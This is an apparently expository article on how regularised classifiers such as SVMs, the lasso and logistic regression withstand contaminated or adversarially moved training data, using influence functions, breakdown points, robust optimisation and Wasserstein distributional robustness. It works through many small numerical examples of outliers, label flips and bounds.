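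With the lasso, a bad point's influence on the nonzero weights is unbounded in both x and y, as it is with ridge regression. The lasso penalty gives less protection than the ridge penalty because |w| is a straight line away from zero, so it adds no curvature and λ does not appear inside the inverse. Any bad point has zero influence on the weights that the lasso has set to zero.

A small fraction of outliers can still change the lasso's slope. Suppose that x has mean 0 and variance 1, that y is unrelated to x, and that the penalty is 2λ|w| with λ = 0.1. The lasso then sets the slope to zero and keeps it there as long as the average of xy is between −0.1 and 0.1. If 0.1% of the data is placed at x = 10, y = 10, the average of xy rises to 0.1 and the slope is still zero. If 1% is placed there, the average rises to 1 and the slope to 0.45. The influence function does not capture this change because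 it describes only what happens as η approaches zero.

Roy, Basu and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2026). They cite earlier work on a class of estimators that share one influence function but withstand very different amounts of contamination. Someone who suspects that 1% or 3% of a training set is bad needs to know the effect of that much contamination.

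### A bound for a fixed share of bad data

Such a statement exists for the SVM and needs no derivatives. Assume the hinge loss, a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ 1 for every x, and no intercept b. Let f be the SVM trained on the clean data, with objective J, and let g be the SVM trained after someone has replaced a share η of the examples, with objective J*.

The hinge loss is convex, and the penalty adds curvature. Moving away from the minimum therefore costs at least λ times the squared distance:

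J(g) ≥ J(f) + λ‖g − f‖² and J*(f) ≥ J*(g) + λ‖g − f‖².

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

2λ‖g − f‖² ≤ [J(g) − J*(g)] − [J(f) − J*(f)].

The two objectives have the same penalty and share all the untouched examples, so only the replaced examples and their replacements remain on the right. When the model changes from f to g, the hinge loss of an example changes by no more than its score does, and its score changes by at most ‖g − f‖. The examples taken out contribute at most η‖g − f‖ and the ones put in contribute the same again. Hence 2λ‖g − f‖² ≤ 2η‖g − f‖, and for every input x

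|g(x) − f(x)| ≤ ‖g − f‖ ≤ η/λ.

Bousquet and Elisseeff, in *Stability and Generalization* (2002), used a similar argument to show that an SVM's training error is a good guide to its error on new data. In their version, deleting one of n examples changes any prediction by at most 1/(2λn). Replacing an example is a deletion plus an addition, so it changes any prediction by at most 1/(λn), which equals η/λ with η = 1/n. Christmann and Steinwart's bound is 2η/λ, twice as large, because their proof uses the curvature of only one of the two objectives.

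The derivation does not depend on how the bad examples arose, so the bound holds under strong contamination and therefore also under weaker attacks that change only the labels.

How useful it is depends on λ. The table shows the largest possible change in a prediction for a training set of 10,000 examples.

| λ | Equivalent C | One bad example | 100 bad examples (η = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
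| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.00005 | 1 | 2 | 200 |

An example on the margin has a score of 1 or −1. At λ = 0.1, bad data can lower a score of 1 to 0.9 at worst. At λ = 0.001, the bound allows the score to fall to −9, so it no longer guarantees that the predicted label stays the same. In terms of C, each bad example can move a prediction by up to 2C, whatever the size of the data set. With C = 1, a single bad example is therefore enough to remove the guarantee for points on the margin. The usual theory lets λ shrink as the sample grows, so the guarantee for a fixed η gets weaker with more data, and the choice of λ has to account for this.

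A point is guaranteed to keep its label only if its clean score is further from zero than η/λ. With η = 1% and λ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.2, so a message with a clean score of 0.9 keeps its label, but one with a score of 0.15 may not. In practice nobody has the clean model, but the bound is symmetric, so it can be applied to scores from the model trained on the suspect data. If that model gives a message a score of 0.9, the clean model would have given it at least 0.7, and hence the same label. One can therefore count the validation messages whose labels are guaranteed to match the clean model's, without knowing which training examples are bad. Those labels may still be wrong, because the clean model can also make mistakes.

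It is tempting to make the bound as small as one likes by raising λ. But this runs into the same problem as the penalised mean. Once λ is ½ or more, no score exceeds 1, every training example pulls with its full weight, and the solution is simply

f(x) = (1/2λ) · average of yᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

Any further increase in λ divides the bound and all the scores by the same number. A label is then guaranteed only if the average of yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) is more than 2η from zero, a condition that does not depend on λ.

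The same formula shows that the bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose all clean examples have the same input, of length one, and the label +1, and that λ = 1. Their score is then 0.5. If an attacker changes 1% of the labels to −1, the score falls to 0.49, a change of exactly η/λ. On realistic data the change is often smaller. With a Gaussian kernel, Christmann and Van Messem expect the effect of bad examples to stay roughly local, because k(x, x′) falls very quickly with the distance between x and x′.

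Anyone relying on the bound should check its remaining assumptions. If inputs can have length R under a linear kernel, the bound becomes R²η/λ, so unscaled inputs of length 10 make it a hundred times larger than inputs of length 1 do. The bound also requires convexity, which is one reason influence functions are harder to use for deep networks.

Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their result extends to an SVM with an intercept. The η/λ bound fails if the intercept b is unpenalised, as a simple example shows. Suppose all the inputs are zero, so that the prediction is just b, and 50.5% of the labels are +1. The hinge loss is smallest at b = 1. Changing 1% of the labels from +1 to −1 moves the minimum to b = −1, so every prediction moves by 2 and changes sign, whatever the value of λ. A common remedy is to add a constant feature of 1 to every input and penalise its weight like the others.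 This makes the guarantee valid again, but it doubles the largest possible k(x, x) and so doubles the bound to 2η/λ.

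## Measuring how much bad data ruins a classifier with breakdown points

Influence functions describe the effect of a vanishing share of bad data. The breakdown point is the share at which an estimate becomes worthless. Donoho and Huber's version for finite samples needs no calculus. Take a sample of n points, let an attacker replace k of them with anything at all, and ask how far the estimate T can move:

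breakdown point = (1/n) · min{k : sup |T(clean sample) − T(sample with k points replaced)| = ∞}.

One bad value can move the mean any distance, so its breakdown point is 1/n. If an attacker replaces two of the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the median stays between 1 and 5, because three clean values remain and the middle value of five must lie between the smallest and largest of them. Replacing three values can put the median anywhere. In general, the median's breakdown point is ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down, so it is 3/5 for five points and 50/100 for a hundred. Some writers, including Loh, count the largest number of bad points an estimator can withstand instead of the smallest number that can ruin it, which gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median of five points.

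Half is also the limit for any equivariant estimate of a centre, meaning one where adding M to every value adds M to the estimate. Davies and Gather (2007) prove this in *The Breakdown Point*. Take the sample 1, 2, 3, 4 and add M to the last two values, which gives 1, 2, 3 + M, 4 + M. This differs in two points from the original sample, and also in two points from the shifted sample 1 + M, 2 + M, 3 + M, 4 + M. An estimate that could withstand two changes would have to stay near its value for the original sample and also near that value plus M, which is impossible when M is large.

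### The lasso breaks down at one point

Least squares regression has a breakdown point of 1/n, like the mean, according to *Outlier-robust neural network training* (2023). In *Sparse Least Trimmed Squares Regression for Analyzing High-Dimensional Large Data Sets*, Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) prove that adding the lasso penalty, which penalises large slopes, leaves the breakdown point at 1/n. The same holds when the absolute loss, or any other symmetric convex loss, replaces the squared loss. They raise the breakdown point by leaving the worst-fitted points out of the sum of losses.

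A small example shows why the penalty is so weak. Suppose 100 points all have x = 1 and y = 1, and the lasso minimises the average squared error plus λ|w| with λ = 0.1. The slope is 0.95. Suppose an attacker then replaces one point with x = 1,000, y = 1,000,000. A slope near zero would add about 10 billion to the average squared error, while the penalty on a slope of 1,000 is only 100, so the lasso moves to a slope of 999.9. Raising λ to 1,000 would set the slope to zero on the clean data, but with the bad point present it only lowers the slope to 999.85. The attacker can make the bad point more extreme and move the slope as far as they like.

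### Why the weights of an SVM never break down

The SVM also combines a penalty with an unbounded convex loss, but by Donoho and Huber's definition its weights never break down, even if the attacker replaces all n examples. In regression the attacker chooses y, so even a model with all weights at zero can have an arbitrarily large loss. An SVM's labels can only be +1 or −1, so the zero classifier has a hinge loss of exactly 1 on every example, including the attacker's. This is why the bound ‖w‖ ≤ 1/√λ from the first section holds.

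The same comparison works for other classifiers. Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, give the general bound √(ℓ(0)/λ), where ℓ(0) is the loss at a score of zero. At λ = 0.01 this is 10 for the hinge loss and 8.3 for the logistic loss. They also show that the weights stay finite without any penalty, as long as no linear boundary separates the two classes in the training data. Dong and Guo (2020), in *Breakdown point of penalized logistic regression*, use the zero classifier to show that the slopes of penalised logistic regression never grow without bound. They give the breakdown point as 1 in the abstract and 0.5 in the theorem. The proof has no limit at 0.5, but the theorem follows a convention that no breakdown point exceeds one half, since beyond that nobody can tell the good data from the bad.

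Regression can reach the same result if the loss is bounded. In *Robust and Sparse Estimators for Linear Regression Models*, Smucler and Yohai (2015) study penalised MM-estimators, whose loss levels off for large errors. The loss from setting all the coefficients to zero is therefore bounded, even when the attacker chooses y. For a fixed penalty, they prove a breakdown point of at least 1 − 1/n, far above the median's.

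A high breakdown point does not guarantee a useful estimator. An estimator that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1. Davies and Gather give a more reasonable-looking example, least squares with the slope cut off at −n and n, where n is the number of observations. It converges to the right answer as clean data accumulate, and its breakdown point is also 1 because the slope cannot leave that range. Yet with 100 observations, a single bad point can move the slope from 1 to 100. They conclude that comparing breakdown points seems useful only among equivariant estimators, whose estimates move with the data. The argument about 1, 2, 3 + M, 4 + M then rules out estimators like these two.

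Penalised estimators are not equivariant, because the penalty always pulls them towards zero. Smucler and Yohai concede that breakdown results for such estimators, including their own theorem, could therefore be called "rather vacuous". They add that a high breakdown point only guarantees that the estimate stays within some bounded region, which may be very large. Valdora and Agostinelli (2025), in *Robust Penalized Estimators for High–Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, agree that a high breakdown point does not ensure good performance, but still consider it desirable.

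The objection applies fully to the SVM, since weights within the bound 1/√λ can still misclassify every clean example. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) avoids the problem by counting how many points an attacker must add before an estimator misses a stated level of accuracy. This count measures what a user cares about, but it depends on the required accuracy and on assumptions about the clean data.

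### Size and direction

A linear classifier uses only the sign of w·x + b, so the length of w is the wrong thing to measure. Dong and Guo illustrate this in their second result, which shows that an attacker can drive all the slopes of a penalised logistic regression with p inputs towards zero by replacing 2p examples. For each input, the attacker places two examples far out along its axis, one with each label. Any noticeable slope then produces a large loss on one of the two. With 20 inputs and 10,000 examples, 40 bad examples (0.4%) are enough.

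Whether this does any harm depends on the rest of the model. In Dong and Guo's model, the intercept then mostly determines the prediction, so every example gets nearly the same predicted probability. But suppose an SVM with one input and no intercept is trained, with λ = 0.01, on 98 examples with y·x = 1 and a contradictory pair at x = 1,000. The pair reduces w from 1 to 0.001. By the usual standard the estimate has collapsed, but because w is still positive, the SVM classifies all 98 good examples correctly.

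Zhao and colleagues therefore measure direction. The angular breakdown point is the smallest fraction of replaced points at which

w · w₀ ≤ 0,

where w is the weight vector after the replacement and w₀ is the best weight vector for the clean population. Since nobody knows w₀ in practice, they also define a sample version that uses the weights trained on the clean sample. In both versions a classifier breaks down when its weights have turned by at least 90°. Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, had earlier asked when a robust variant of the SVM stops giving information about the clean data. Werner (2021), in *Quantitative robustness of instance ranking problems*, later made a similar change for methods that sort items into an order. Their penalised weights never diverge either, so Werner counts an attack as successful when it can reverse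 the order.

Linear classifiers are fragile by the angular measure. Zhao and colleagues prove that, whatever the strength of the penalty, the breakdown point is 1/n for the squared loss and for every decreasing loss that grows without limit on misclassified points, such as the hinge, logistic and exponential losses. Their proof places one example extremely far from the origin, so that its features times its label point opposite to w₀. Any weight vector that points clearly towards w₀ has an enormous loss on this example, which effectively rules out half of all directions, including that of w₀.

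In their illustration, each class has 100 points scattered around (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and the best possible classifier misclassifies about 16% of new points. Replacing one positive example with an outlier near (−240, 0) raised the error of the SVM to 44.5%, and that of logistic regression and AdaBoost, a boosting method that uses the exponential loss, to 45%. All three weight vectors turned by more than 90° but remained finite in length.

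A classifier can perform badly without reaching the 90° threshold for breakdown. In this illustration, a boundary through the origin whose weights are 80° off would misclassify 43% of new points. A high angular breakdown point is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

### One bad point against 99 good ones

A calculation in one dimension shows exactly how a single point wins. Suppose that 100 clean training points all have y·x = 1, so x = 1 for the positive examples and x = −1 for the negative ones. An SVM without an intercept computes f(x) = wx, and any positive w classifies everything correctly. Now an attacker replaces one point with a point at y·x = −100. The SVM minimises

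λw² + (1/100) [99 max(0, 1 − w) + max(0, 1 + 100w)].

Raising w from 0 by a small amount h lowers the loss of each good point by h, a total of 99h, but raises the loss of the bad point by 100h. The average loss therefore rises by 0.01h, and the penalty rises too. Because the objective is convex, its minimum cannot lie at a positive w. Lowering w from 0 by h instead reduces the average loss by 0.01h and adds only λh² to the penalty, which is less than 0.01h when h is small enough. The minimum therefore lies at a negative w for every λ above zero.

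For λ up to ½ the solution is w = −0.01, the point at which the loss on the outlier reaches zero. For larger λ it is −0.005/λ. In both cases the SVM classifies the bad point correctly and misclassifies the 99 good ones. The penalty cannot prevent this because it is the same for w and −w. It affects how far w moves from zero, but the sign of w depends only on the data. For λ up to ½, the length of w has fallen from 1 to 0.01, well within the bound 1/√λ.

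The example also shows what the figure 1/n leaves out. If the bad point were at −98 instead of −100, the good points would win. More generally, m bad points at y·x = −c reverse the direction when

mc > n − m.

To break the classifier, a single outlier among 10,000 examples would have to be more than 9,999 times as long as the clean ones. An attacker with less extreme inputs needs more of them, for example ten out of 100 if each is ten times as long as the clean examples. A breakdown point of 1/n therefore assumes that inputs can be any length, and limiting their length should make the classifier harder to break.

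### What limiting the inputs achieves

Clipping shortens any input longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, it moves the bad point from −100 to −1, so the 99 good points outweigh it and w is positive again. With c = 1, reversing the direction requires m > n − m, so the attacker needs more than half of the points. At exactly half, w is zero, which already counts as an angular breakdown.

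Dividing all the inputs by the largest length would still let the direction reverse, because the bad point would be at −1 and the good ones at only 0.01. The figure of one half also depends on the good points lying as far out as clipping allows. If they had y·x = 0.1, ten bad points out of 100 would be enough to reverse the direction.

A bounded kernel does the same job as clipping, since it limits the length of every mapped input. Zhao and colleagues prove that with such a kernel the number of bad points needed for an angular breakdown grows in proportion to n. Their reasoning starts from the bound on the weights, which keeps every single hinge loss below 1 + 1/√λ (without an intercept). Each bad point can then shift the objective by only a limited amount. They compare this with the gap δ between the lowest value of the clean objective and its lowest value among weights at 90° or more from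 the right direction. The breakdown point is at least

δ / [4(1 + 1/√λ)].

Polynomial kernels have no such protection if the inputs are unbounded. When the kernel's feature space has d dimensions, d bad points are always enough to break down the classifier.

The η/λ bound from the previous section leads to a second guarantee, which is easier to compute. For inputs of length at most one and no intercept, replacing a share η of the examples moves the weights by at most η/λ. Turning a vector by 90° or more means moving it by at least its own length. The direction can therefore break down only if

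η ≥ λ‖w‖.

The next table applies both guarantees to the clipped example with a large number of points.

| λ | Clean weight w | Guarantee of Zhao and colleagues | Guarantee λ‖w‖ | Actual breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.25% | 1% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 6.25% | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.1% | 50% | 50% |

For these data, both guarantees are far below the actual breakdown point when λ is small. The actual breakdown point doesn't depend on λ here, so a stronger penalty improves the guarantees without changing how much bad data the classifier can withstand. The guarantee λ‖w‖ cannot exceed one half, because an SVM with inputs of length at most one always has ‖w‖ ≤ 1/(2λ).

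Someone who has only the suspect data can still use this guarantee, because the η/λ bound works in both directions. Let w be the weights of the model trained on those data. If η is below λ‖w‖, the angle θ between w and the unknown clean weights satisfies

sin θ ≤ η/(λ‖w‖).

For example, with λ = 0.01, ‖w‖ = 5 and η = 1%, the ratio is 0.2, so the clean weights lie within 12° of the trained ones.

### An experiment with flipped labels

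Zhao and colleagues also tested the angular measure on a dataset of 569 breast tumours described by 30 features. They trained on 100 cases, randomly flipped up to 50 of the labels, and repeated this 100 times. With 50 flips, the SVM broke down in 48% of the runs, logistic regression and AdaBoost each in 61%, and a classifier with a bounded, S-shaped loss in 8%.

The last figure, 8%, must reflect information from outside the training labels, because flipping a random half of them destroys all the information they contain. Flipping the other half instead is equally likely and gives exactly the opposite labels, so any method that treats the two classes alike should end up reversed about half the time. The outside information probably came from the separate set of 100 cases used for tuning, since the experiment flipped only training labels. The result suggests that a small clean tuning set can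 be valuable, but it doesn't show that a bounded loss can work with 50% label noise without clean data.

### Checking the intercept separately

The bound 1/√λ applies only to penalised weights, and most software does not penalise the intercept b. Zhao and colleagues note that b stays finite as long as the data contain both classes. Once the weights are bounded, a very large b would cause a very large loss on any remaining clean example of the negative class, and a very negative b would do the same for the positive class. An attacker must therefore eliminate one class completely to send b to infinity. If 2% of the training set is spam, the attacker must replace all of that spam with messages labelled legitimate.

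Much less bad data is enough to make b harmful, as the previous section showed, but the angular breakdown point does not measure this because it depends only on w. An SVM with λ = 1, trained on 50 points at x = 1 with label +1 and 50 at x = −1 with label −1, learns w = 0.5 and b = 0 and classifies every point correctly. If we replace one negative example with another copy of the positive one, the positive class has a majority of 51 to 49, and the SVM learns w = 0.49 and b = 0.51. The direction of w has not changed, but the score at x = −1 is now 0.02, so the classifier labels all 100 points positive.

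If the penalty includes b, the same replacement gives w = 0.5 and b = 0.01, and the score at x = −1 is −0.49, which has the correct sign. If b is left unpenalised, checking each class's error rate separately on trusted data can reveal a shifted intercept, because the shift raises one rate and lowers the other.

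## Which input changes the SVM penalty protects against

The SVM penalty cannot stop a single distant point from reversing a linear classifier, but it protects against smaller changes to the inputs. Xu and colleagues proved the equivalence for an opponent who may move the inputs, provided the lengths of the moves add up to at most c.

### The theorem and its proof

Suppose that no linear boundary classifies all n training points correctly. Then the weights w and intercept b that minimise

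c‖w‖ + Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

are the same ones that minimise the worst-case loss

max Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ + δᵢ)) over all moves with ‖δ₁‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖ ≤ c.

The penalty here is the length of w, not its square, and the loss is a sum, not an average.

The proof compares the two expressions for fixed w and b. Moving an input by δ changes its score by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖ times the length of δ. The hinge loss never changes faster than the score, so moves with a total length of c add at most c‖w‖ to the summed loss.

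The other half of the proof shows that the opponent can always reach this limit. Because the data are not separable, every boundary misclassifies at least one point. That point lies on the sloping part of the hinge loss, where lowering y f(x) by one unit raises the loss by one unit. If the opponent uses the whole budget to move this point in the direction −yw, y f(x) falls by c‖w‖ and the loss rises by the same amount. The two expressions are therefore equal for every w and b, so they have the same minimum.

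For example, suppose f(x) = x, so w = 1 and b = 0, and there are three training points. Two have the label +1 and lie at x = 2 and x = 0.5. The third also lies at x = 0.5 but has the label −1, so no boundary can classify all three correctly. Their values of y f(x) are 2, 0.5 and −0.5, and their hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.5.

| How the opponent spends c = 1 | y f(x) afterwards | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|
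| Not at all | 2, 0.5, −0.5 | 2 |
| All on the first point | 1, 0.5, −0.5 | 2 |
| A third on each point | 1.67, 0.17, −0.83 | 2.67 |
| All on the third point | 2, 0.5, −1.5 | 3 |

The worst-case loss is 3, which equals the original loss of 2 plus c‖w‖ = 1. Using the whole budget on the second point would also give 3. The first point has y f(x) above 1, so perturbing it adds no loss until that value falls below 1.

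### Reading the budget off a trained model

In the common form of the SVM with C, dividing the objective by C turns the squared penalty into ‖w‖²/(2C), whose slope along w is ‖w‖/C. The slope of c‖w‖ is c. Both objectives are convex, so a nonzero w that is optimal for one is also optimal for the other when

c = ‖w‖/C.

With C = 1 and ‖w‖ = 5, the total budget is 5, or 0.0005 per point for 10,000 training points. If inputs have length at most one, this average movement is tiny, but the total is enough to move two points from one end of the range to the other. In the form with λ, the total budget is 2λn‖w‖, or 2λ‖w‖ per point.

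For any fixed classifier on non-separable data, the worst-case loss is the summed training loss plus c‖w‖ at every budget c, so c is not a limit up to which the classifier is safe. The c read off a trained SVM is the budget at which no other linear classifier has a smaller worst-case loss. Suppose one classifier has a training loss of 400 and ‖w‖ = 5, and another has 410 and ‖w‖ = 2. The first has the smaller worst-case loss at c = 1 (405 against 412), but the second does at c = 5 (420 against 425).

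If someone disturbed the training inputs by a total of at most c, the formula implies that the loss on the undisturbed inputs is at most the training loss plus c‖w‖. The same bound applies if the training inputs are correct and the classifier is later applied to disturbed copies of them.

Raising λ raises the budget c, but less than proportionally, because ‖w‖ shrinks. For a classifier without an intercept, the budget also has a ceiling at the length of Σ yᵢxᵢ. Once c reaches it, the penalty outweighs anything the classifier could gain from nonzero weights, so zero weights minimise the worst-case loss and the classifier learns nothing from the data.

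Xu and colleagues suggest setting c to the expected total disturbance when the user knows roughly how noisy the inputs are. This works because the penalised objective is linear in c, so averaging it over an uncertain budget gives the same objective with the average budget. For example, if 10,000 measurements have rounding errors of average length 0.001, c is 10. A more cautious user can choose a larger c, so that the total disturbance has only a small chance, such as 5%, of exceeding it.

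### Where the guarantee stops

The opponent in the theorem cannot change labels, but without an intercept, changing the label of x has the same effect on the hinge loss as replacing x by −x, a move of length 2‖x‖. For inputs of length at most one, each changed label therefore uses at most 2 of the budget of 5, so the budget covers two changed labels out of 10,000. In general, it covers changes to a share λ‖w‖ of the labels, the same share that the second guarantee in the previous section allowed before the direction of w could break down. At common settings, the penalty therefore protects against only a handful of wrong labels.

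Moving a single point can far exceed the whole budget. In the previous section's example, the attacker moved one of 100 points from y·x = 1 to −100, a distance of 101. With λ = 0.01, the reversed SVM has a budget of only 2λn‖w‖ = 0.02, so the bound does not cover this attack. A larger budget does not help either. The sum of yᵢxᵢ over these 100 points is −1, so any budget c of 1 or more gives w = 0, which replaces the reversed classifier with a useless one.

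If the data are separable, the loss plus c‖w‖ is only an upper bound on the worst case. Suppose there are two points, x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1, no intercept, and a budget of c = 0.5. With w = 2, both points have y f(x) = 2. The opponent can lower one of these values to 1, where the hinge loss is still zero, so the worst-case loss is 0. But the penalised objective at w = 2 is 1, and its minimum lies at w = 1, where the worst-case loss is 0.5. The SVM's guarantee is still valid, but the SVM is no longer the best reply to this opponent. The exception matters in practice because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a Gaussian kernel always separates the training data. (Identical inputs with different labels are the obvious exception.)

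Finally, the guarantee concerns the loss of one fixed classifier and does not imply that retraining on the moved data would give a similar one. Suppose 50 points have y·x = 1 and 50 have y·x = −0.99, with no intercept and λ = 0.01. The SVM learns w = 0.25, and its budget is 0.5. If the opponent uses the whole budget to move a single point from 1 to 0.5, the values of y·x sum to zero and the retrained SVM has w = 0. The theorem still holds, because the old weight has a summed loss of 100 on the new data, as predicted, but this is no better than the zero classifier's loss.

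Influence functions and the η/λ bound concern retraining. Xu and colleagues add that these tools are only for analysing a given method, whereas robust optimisation is used to design a method from a description of the disturbance.

### Choosing the norm to match the disturbance

So far, distance has meant ordinary Euclidean length. The theorem holds for any norm, but the penalty must then use the dual norm,

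‖w‖* = the largest value of w·δ over all δ of length at most one.

The dual norm of w is the most that a move of unit length can change the score. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so the usual penalty protects against moves of limited Euclidean length. The table shows what an opponent can do to a misclassified point with label −1 by moving it a length of at most 1 when w = (3, 4).

| What the budget limits | Worst move | Rise in the loss | Matching penalty |
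|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length of the move | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | Euclidean length of w |
| Largest change in any one feature | (1, 1) | 7 | Sum of the absolute weights |
| Sum of the changes over all features | (0, 1) | 4 | Largest absolute weight |

A spammer who adds or removes a few words changes only a few of the thousands of word counts, which suggests limiting the total size of the changes. The matching penalty is on the largest weight, and it stops the filter from relying too much on any one word. When a camera or sensor array has a small error in every reading, a limit on the largest change fits better, and the matching penalty is the one used in the lasso.

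The difference grows with the number of features. Suppose a classifier has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.05. The Euclidean length of w is 5, but the sum of the absolute weights is 500. A change of 0.01 in every feature can therefore move a score by 5. A Euclidean penalty does limit this damage, but the change has a Euclidean length of 1 even though it is barely visible in any single feature.

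Scaling the features is also a choice of norm. Xu and colleagues note that giving all features the same variance, a common step before training, amounts to assuming that the noise in each feature is proportional to its spread. To check such assumptions on real data, they propose splitting the training set in half, treating one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and looking at the direction and size of the differences. This measures natural variation, and an attacker has no reason to follow the same pattern.

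### A separate budget for every input

A shared budget is a strange description of a spammer who rewords every message a little. Each message has its own limit, and nothing the spammer saves on one can go into another. The norm-bounded perturbations described earlier work this way, with a separate budget ε for each input. The worst-case loss of a linear classifier then also has a simple formula,

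Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ) + ε‖w‖*).

The extra term is now inside each hinge loss. This requires no assumption about separability, because the worst move for each point lowers y f(x) by exactly ε‖w‖*, however the other points move. A point has zero loss only if it lies at least 1/‖w‖* + ε from the boundary, in the norm that limits the moves. Training on the worst permitted version of each input is called adversarial training. Neural networks require a search for that version, but for linear models this formula gives the worst-case loss directly. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) uses the corresponding formula for logistic regression, where limiting the change in each feature puts the sum of the absolute weights inside each loss.

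In the three-point example, letting every input move by up to ε = 1 raises the summed loss from 2 to 4. An ordinary penalty for the same total movement would add 3, giving 5. This overstates the increase because the first point can move a distance of 1 without incurring any loss.

The two kinds of budget can also favour different weights. In an example with 100 points, one input and no intercept, 90 points have y·x = 1 and ten have the wrong label, so that y·x = −1. The points can move by an average of 0.5, under either a shared total of 50 or a separate limit of 0.5 for each point.

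| Average loss | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No movement | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Shared total of 50 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| At most 0.5 for each point | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Under the shared budget, w = 1 is best, because the opponent can move one mislabelled point 50 units, and the loss from that move grows with w. Under separate budgets, w = 2 is best. The larger weight keeps the 90 good points at y f(x) = 1 even after a move of 0.5, and the opponent cannot use the good points' budgets to move the ten mislabelled points further. Adversarial training can therefore increase the weights, which an ordinary penalty never does.

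Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative because such budgets allow the worst disturbance to hit every example at once. They cite experiments in which an ordinary regularised classifier often did better than one with separate budgets when the disturbance was neutral noise. Their objection is reasonable for random measurement errors, which rarely all point in the worst direction, but it is weaker for spam, because a spammer can push every message in that direction.

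After training, an attacker who can move an input by at most ε cannot change its predicted label if |f(x)| exceeds ε‖w‖*. With ‖w‖ = 5 and ε = 0.1 in the Euclidean norm, every score above 0.5 or below −0.5 is safe. Anyone with a linear classifier can count how many validation examples meet this condition, whatever loss and penalty were used in training.

### From moving points to moving probability

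The theorem's exception for separable data disappears if the opponent may split points. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn the first into the second. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) often prepares for the worst of all distributions within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the training data. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) states the result for the hinge loss. With fixed labels and inputs that can take any value, the worst-case average loss is

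(1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)) + ρ‖w‖*.

This is the ordinary norm penalty again, with ρ in place of c/n, but the result now holds for separable data too. In the earlier example with two points, w = 2 and c = 0.5, the opponent could not cause any loss by moving whole points. The matching radius is ρ = 0.25. If the opponent instead moves 1% of the probability by 25, y f(x) falls from 2 to −48 for that 1%, where the loss becomes 49 and adds 0.49 to the average. Moving smaller shares further brings the increase arbitrarily close to ρ‖w‖ = 0.5.

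Kuhn and colleagues show that, in general, the worst case over such a set is at most the average loss plus ρ times the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data. For a convex loss on an unrestricted space, this bound is exact. They also describe the extreme distributions, in which a vanishing amount of probability moves towards infinity while the average distance moved stays finite. If the inputs have limited length, probability cannot move that far, and the penalty may overstate the worst case.

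Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, apply the same reasoning to regression. With fixed outputs, the weight on the penalty is ρ for the ε-insensitive loss and ρ times the threshold for Huber's loss. They also argue that moving probability is more practical than moving whole points, because when the data do not meet a condition such as non-separability, nobody has an efficient algorithm for the whole-point version, but the Wasserstein version remains easy to solve.

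This view also offers a reason why regularised classifiers do well on new data, since new examples are in effect slightly moved copies of old ones. Xu and colleagues prove this by dividing the input space into small cells and pairing training and test examples that share a cell and a label. As the sample grows, the unpaired share shrinks to zero, and the penalty protects against the small shift between the examples in each pair. The proof needs a kernel that keeps nearby inputs close in feature space. Their counterexample is a kernel that equals 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. An SVM with this kernel can fit its training data and still be wrong on half of all new examples.

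The argument is weaker as an explanation for realistic sample sizes. With 30 features between −1 and 1 and paired examples at most 0.1 apart, the construction needs about 10⁶¹ cells, and the proof gives a useful bound only when the examples outnumber the cells. The Wasserstein version has the same difficulty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a convergence rate of n^(−1/(d+1)) for d features, so halving the distance between the sample and the true distribution takes about two billion times as much data when there are 30 features. To get a rate that does not depend on the number of features, they must also limit the size of the classifier, which brings back the older explanation of why the penalty works.

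### Putting a price on changed labels

In the Wasserstein setting, fixed labels correspond to an infinite cost for changing one. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues find this assumption counterintuitive, because it pretends that the outputs are free of any uncertainty, and they recommend a finite cost κ instead. Suppose that each changed label costs as much as moving the input by κ, and write h(z) = max(0, 1 − z) for the hinge loss. The standard duality argument then gives the worst-case average loss

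min over t ≥ ‖w‖* of ρt + (1/n) Σ max[h(yᵢ f(xᵢ)), h(−yᵢ f(xᵢ)) − κt].

Here t converts units of budget into units of loss. For each example, the opponent compares the present loss with the loss after a label change, minus t times the budget that the change uses. If κ is infinite, the opponent never gains by changing a label, the best t is ‖w‖*, and the formula reduces to the ordinary penalty.

Without an intercept and with inputs of Euclidean length at most one, any finite κ of 2 or more gives exactly the ordinary penalty, because reflecting an input uses no more of the budget than changing its label. A smaller κ does change the classifier. At κ = 0.5, a total budget of 5 allows ten changed labels, compared with two at κ = 2. For a correctly classified point on or inside the margin, changing the label uses the budget better than moving the input if the point lies more than κ/2 from the boundary,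 so the opponent prefers to relabel examples that the classifier gets right with some confidence.

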